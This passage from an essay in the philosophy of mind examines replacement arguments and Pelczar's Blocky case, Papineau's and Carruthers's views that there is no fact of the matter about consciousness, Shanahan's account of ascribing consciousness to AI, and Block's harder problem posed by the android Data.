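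Pelczar adapts the dancing argument to defend a much coarser grain. He imagines Blocky, whose brain is just like yours except that an automated workbook of spreadsheets does the job of his visual cortex. The workbook sends the rest of Blocky's brain the signals that your visual cortex would send, but it works quite differently inside. Flipping a switch connects your visual cortex to the rest of Blocky's brain and his workbook to the rest of yours.

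After the flip, Blocky's brain is physically just like yours was, so his visual experience should be like yours. If it was very different before, it has changed dramatically. Pelczar argues that it hasn't. The premises he regards as controversial are that the flip can't change Blocky's beliefs, and that a sane, sober person can't wrongly believe that their experience has stayed the same through such a change. So Blocky's experience was like yours all along. Pelczar concludes that any brain with the same inputs and outputs as yours would have your experience, including Blockhead's, which consists entirely of a workbook.

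We can see what the reasoning depends on by writing it in a general form. Let $J$ be the judgements that a rational and attentive person makes about their own experience, and let $s$ and $s'$ be the states on either side of a switch. If we ignore differences too small to notice, the argument is:

$$\begin{aligned} g(s) = g(s') \ &\Rightarrow\ J(s) = J(s') \\ J(s) = J(s') \ &\Rightarrow\ E(s) = E(s') \\ \text{therefore}\quad g(s) = g(s') \ &\Rightarrow\ E(s) = E(s') \end{aligned}$$

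The argument has this form whatever description $g$ we choose, and its conclusion is exactly as coarse as the description we assume fixes judgements. Chalmers assumes that neuron-level organisation fixes them. Pelczar assumes that inputs and outputs do, because he has argued separately that beliefs are input-output properties of the brain. A functionalist who thinks that judging consists of competition and broadcast could use the same reasoning to support G2. So we can't use replacement arguments to find the critical grain for experience unless we already know the grain for judgement.

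It is fairly easy to accept that the flip doesn't change Blocky's beliefs, because he presumably forms them in the rest of his brain, which is still made of neurons and receives the same signals as before. That is harder to accept if the workbook also replaces the areas that form beliefs. Blockhead has nothing but a workbook, so his beliefs are the same as yours only if a workbook can have beliefs, which most functionalists deny. They could accept the conclusion about the visual cortex but reject the one about the whole brain.

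Theorists who think that experience depends on processing within the visual areas will reject even the conclusion about the visual cortex. They will say that Blocky fails to notice the change because it doesn't affect what the rest of his brain receives. Cohen and Dennett's imaginary patient is the reverse case, with colour areas that worked normally but couldn't influence anything else.

The conclusion about whole brains also has odd consequences. Suppose an actor controls your body by radio and imitates you so well that the link between your nerves gives exactly the outputs your brain would give for the same inputs. By Pelczar's reasoning, when someone hurts your body, there is a subject who feels your pain, even if the actor feels fine. Pelczar accepts something similar about belief in the case of Nestor, where one person's brain is part of the wiring that controls another person's body.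 He says Nestor is two agents, one nested inside the other. This is consistent, but it depends entirely on his view of belief, and many people would take it as a reason to reject that view.

### Papineau and Carruthers on having no fact to find

Everyone in this dispute over replacement assumes that there is a right answer, but the materialist David Papineau denies this. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, he expects us to learn many exciting things about consciousness from science. But he argues that science will never pinpoint one material property that constitutes being in pain, seeing something red, or being conscious at all. He thinks this is because our concepts of experience are too vague to pick out one property, not because science will miss some hidden fact.

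Papineau's example is a silicon doppelganger that has the same structure as a human in pain but a different physical realiser. In humans, pain's structure and realiser always occur together, and people have only ever used the word "pain" when both were present. Our past use of the word doesn't settle whether it applies to the doppelganger, so Papineau concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether the doppelganger is in pain.

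A similar thing can happen with ordinary words. Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, discusses an Arctic people whose word for the whale oil they use every day might or might not cover a petroleum product that looks and works like it. The word covers the new product if it stands for anything with the right look and use, but not if it stands for a chemical kind. The speakers may never have had a reason to mean one rather than the other.

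This is compatible with pain being real. Papineau insists that physicalists accept that pain feels like something, and hold that being in a certain physical state feels like something. When a person stubs a toe, there is a fact about whether it hurts. The vagueness matters only for creatures that have only some of the properties that go together in us. In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, Brown and Papineau extend the approach to a dispute among materialists. Illusionists say phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist and other physicalists say it does, although both agree that everything concrete is made of fundamental physical things. Brown and Papineau argue that neither side is right.

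Peter Carruthers reached a similar conclusion about animals in a 2019 book. He accepts global workspace theory for humans. Other animals have systems that resemble our workspace in some respects, to varying degrees, and differ in others. But we get our concept of feeling something from our own case, and that concept neither allows for degrees nor includes a list of which respects matter. Carruthers concludes that for many animals there is no fact about whether the concept applies. He thinks we lose nothing by this, because once we know how an animal's mind resembles and differs from ours, there is no further property to discover. This would explain why theorists have such trouble with the specificity problem, which asks how simple a workspace can be.

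The four-step argument removes the distinction between correlates and constitution by identifying the basis of consciousness, while Papineau and Carruthers remove it by denying that there is a single basis. In their view, several properties accompany consciousness in humans, and none has a better claim than the others to be what consciousness consists in. If they are right, a functionalist who divides credence among G1, G2, G3 and G4 is making the same kind of mistake as someone who estimates the probability that a heap begins at exactly 312 grains of sand.

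*Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) finds several problems with Papineau's argument and concludes that it fails. One is that the meaning of "pain" may not depend only on the cases in which people have used it. Physicists who knew only helium would have been wrong to identify temperature with mean square speed, because how heat flows between gases doesn't depend on how anyone uses a word. If something similar holds for pain, the doppelganger either has it or doesn't, even if no one can tell.

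### Shanahan's weightless "is"

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a thought experiment against integrated information theory, whose supporters say that a digital simulation of a brain would feel nothing. Tiny robots secretly transfer the work of Giulio Tononi's neurons to an outside computer, one neuron at a time, until a simulation controls his body. The simulated Tononi still insists that he is conscious. When he learns what happened, he has to stop claiming to be conscious, reject the evidence, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan thinks he would give up the objection.

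Then Shanahan imagines that someone tortures the simulated Tononi, erases the memory, and switches the biological neurons back on. If the theory is right, nobody has suffered, so Tononi should be happy to go through this for $10,000. Shanahan doubts that any supporter of the theory would agree to it. They probably would refuse, but a small chance that the theory is wrong would be reason enough. The story also goes further than Chalmers's, because an ordinary computer has no separate physical part for each neuron.

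Shanahan doesn't conclude that functionalism is true. He thinks functionalists have the same difficulty with self-knowledge, since nobody examines their brain's functional organisation before saying they are conscious. In his view, "I am conscious" isn't a claim that someone could check. He compares it to a magician stepping out of a box and shouting "Ta da!" The magician is presenting himself, so it would make no sense for the audience to ask for proof.

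Shanahan thinks a theory of consciousness should tell us under what conditions we ascribe consciousness to something. He treats "consciousness is x" as shorthand for "we say something is conscious when x", and holds that the word "is" should be "metaphysically weightless". On this reading, functionalists claim that we describe a system as conscious when it has a certain organisation, which scientists still have to work out, and behaves accordingly. Science can also change how we use the word "conscious". He thinks we should wait until we can interact with human-level AI before deciding whether to treat it as conscious.

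Papineau can still say that a human's pain is a material state, although the concept has borderline cases. Shanahan sees no need for claims about what consciousness consists in, so for him the question of constitution doesn't arise. A correlate is useful to him if it helps people decide what to call conscious.

His advice is harder to follow when people disagree. Two people might watch everything an android does, look inside it, and still reach different conclusions about whether it can feel pain. On Shanahan's view, they have different attitudes towards the android and may eventually come to share one. But people who worry about hurting it are worried about what it feels, and it is hard to believe that what it feels depends on the attitude they settle on.

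### Block's harder problem

Block takes this worry seriously. He calls himself a phenomenal realist, meaning he thinks consciousness is real and can't be defined in functional terms by reflection alone. There may be facts about who is conscious that we can't discover even when we know all the functional facts. He is also a naturalist who assumes by default that consciousness has a physical nature. He argues that these two commitments are in tension.

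Block's example is Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*. Block supposes that Data shares the organisation that common sense attributes to us, and whatever follows from it, but nothing more. A pain makes him moan, as it does us. But he needn't conform to the Weber–Fechner law, which describes how the smallest difference we can notice between two stimuli grows with their intensity. His brain, which might be etched silicon, works on different physical principles from ours. Block doesn't say exactly which common-sense facts he includes, so the level of detail at which Data matches us is a little uncertain.

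Data's similarity to us is a reason to think that he is conscious, but further discoveries could cancel that reason. If the state that played the role of pain in some other android was one that in humans only regulates the pituitary gland, without any feeling, that would weaken the case for the android's consciousness even though it behaved like us. Block stipulates that we discover nothing like this about Data. He thinks that Data's different construction isn't enough to make it rational to believe that Data lacks experience, and that Data's behaviour isn't enough to make it rational to believe that Data has it. We also have no idea what would be enough.

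Research on humans can't easily supply the missing evidence. For instance, people's judgements of how intense a stimulus feels follow a power law:

$$S = kI^{a}$$

Here $I$ is the intensity of the stimulus, $S$ is how intense it seems, and $k$ and $a$ are constants that differ between the senses. If $a$ were 0.5, a stimulus would have to be four times as strong to seem twice as strong. Suppose Data's judgements don't follow this law. That is evidence against his being conscious if the law is a law of consciousness, but not if it is only a law of the human way of realising consciousness. Block says that we can't find out which kind of law it is without finding out whether creatures like Data are conscious.

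Brian McLaughlin objected that we have less reason to attribute consciousness to Data than Block allows. We think that babies are conscious, although they function very differently from adults, because their brains are physically like ours. We would have little reason to think that a robot that functioned just like a baby was conscious. McLaughlin concluded that physical similarity outweighs functional similarity as evidence of consciousness. Block accepts that physical similarity is much of our reason for believing in other minds, but denies that it is our only reason. Similar behaviour may have a similar cause, and in Data's case the shared cause could be consciousness, realised differently.

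Papineau and Hartry Field suggested to Block that there is no fact of the matter about Data. Block replies by comparing Data with the oil. The Arctic people could invent a term, "oily stuff", for anything with the right look and use, and no question about the petroleum product would remain. He thinks no new word would settle the question about Data. If we invented "consciousish" and stipulated that it didn't depend on any hidden physical nature, we could still ask whether Data's state feels the same as ours.

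He is right that the question seems to remain. But Papineau can say that "feels the same" is as vague as "conscious", so restating the question in those words doesn't show that it has an answer. This reply would convince only someone who already doubts that there must be a fact about what Data feels. Block's argument likewise depends on the realism that Papineau rejects.

### Which premise a functionalist can reject

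An analytic functionalist avoids Block's problem by rejecting phenomenal realism. If the meaning of "conscious" specifies a role we already know from common sense, then Data, whose states play that role, is conscious, and no discovery about his silicon could cast doubt on that. Papineau instead avoids the problem by denying that there is a fact about whether Data is conscious.

A lawful functionalist such as Chalmers can reject Block's naturalism, because he doesn't assume that consciousness is physical. But he doesn't know whether any law connects Data's organisation to experience. The fading and dancing qualia arguments don't apply, because Data doesn't share our fine-grained organisation. Pelczar holds that brains with similar inputs and outputs have similar experiences, so he could count Data as conscious, but only by relying on the view of belief that most functionalists reject.

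A psychofunctionalist has a harder time, because she wants to keep both commitments. She thinks consciousness is a real property that science will discover, and Block counts her view as realist. She could identify consciousness with its total functional role in humans, including every effect that psychologists ever find. Data would then lack it, but Block says this begs the question. Or she could identify it with the common-sense role that Data shares. But suppose psychologists discovered that pain raises the perceived pitch of sounds. The common-sense role would help explain why pain makes people say "ouch" but not why it changes perceived pitch, and there is no good reason for the two effects to need different kinds of explanation.

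The psychofunctionalist might look for something in between, such as the workspace described at G2. Martine Nida-Rümelin pointed out to Block that Data shares with us not only the common-sense role but also a vast number of properties that follow from it, any of which might be the nature of consciousness. Block answers that we can eliminate some of them, such as having complex inputs and outputs, because mindless computers have them too, but he admits that others may be harder to dismiss.

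To choose among the rest, she would need the kind of reason we have for accepting other scientific identities. Block says we accept that freezing is the formation of a lattice of molecules because this explains, for example, why ice floats. Glass hardens without forming a lattice, so we treat its hardening as a different process from freezing, even though the result is similar. No question about experience arises here, so scientists can draw the line wherever it gives the best explanations. The psychofunctionalist could draw a line between humans and Data in the same way, but as a realist she would have to admit that he might be conscious anyway. She can avoid this only by giving up her realism, at least about creatures as different from us as Data. Block doesn't argue for any particular way out, and he allows that we might live with the problem.
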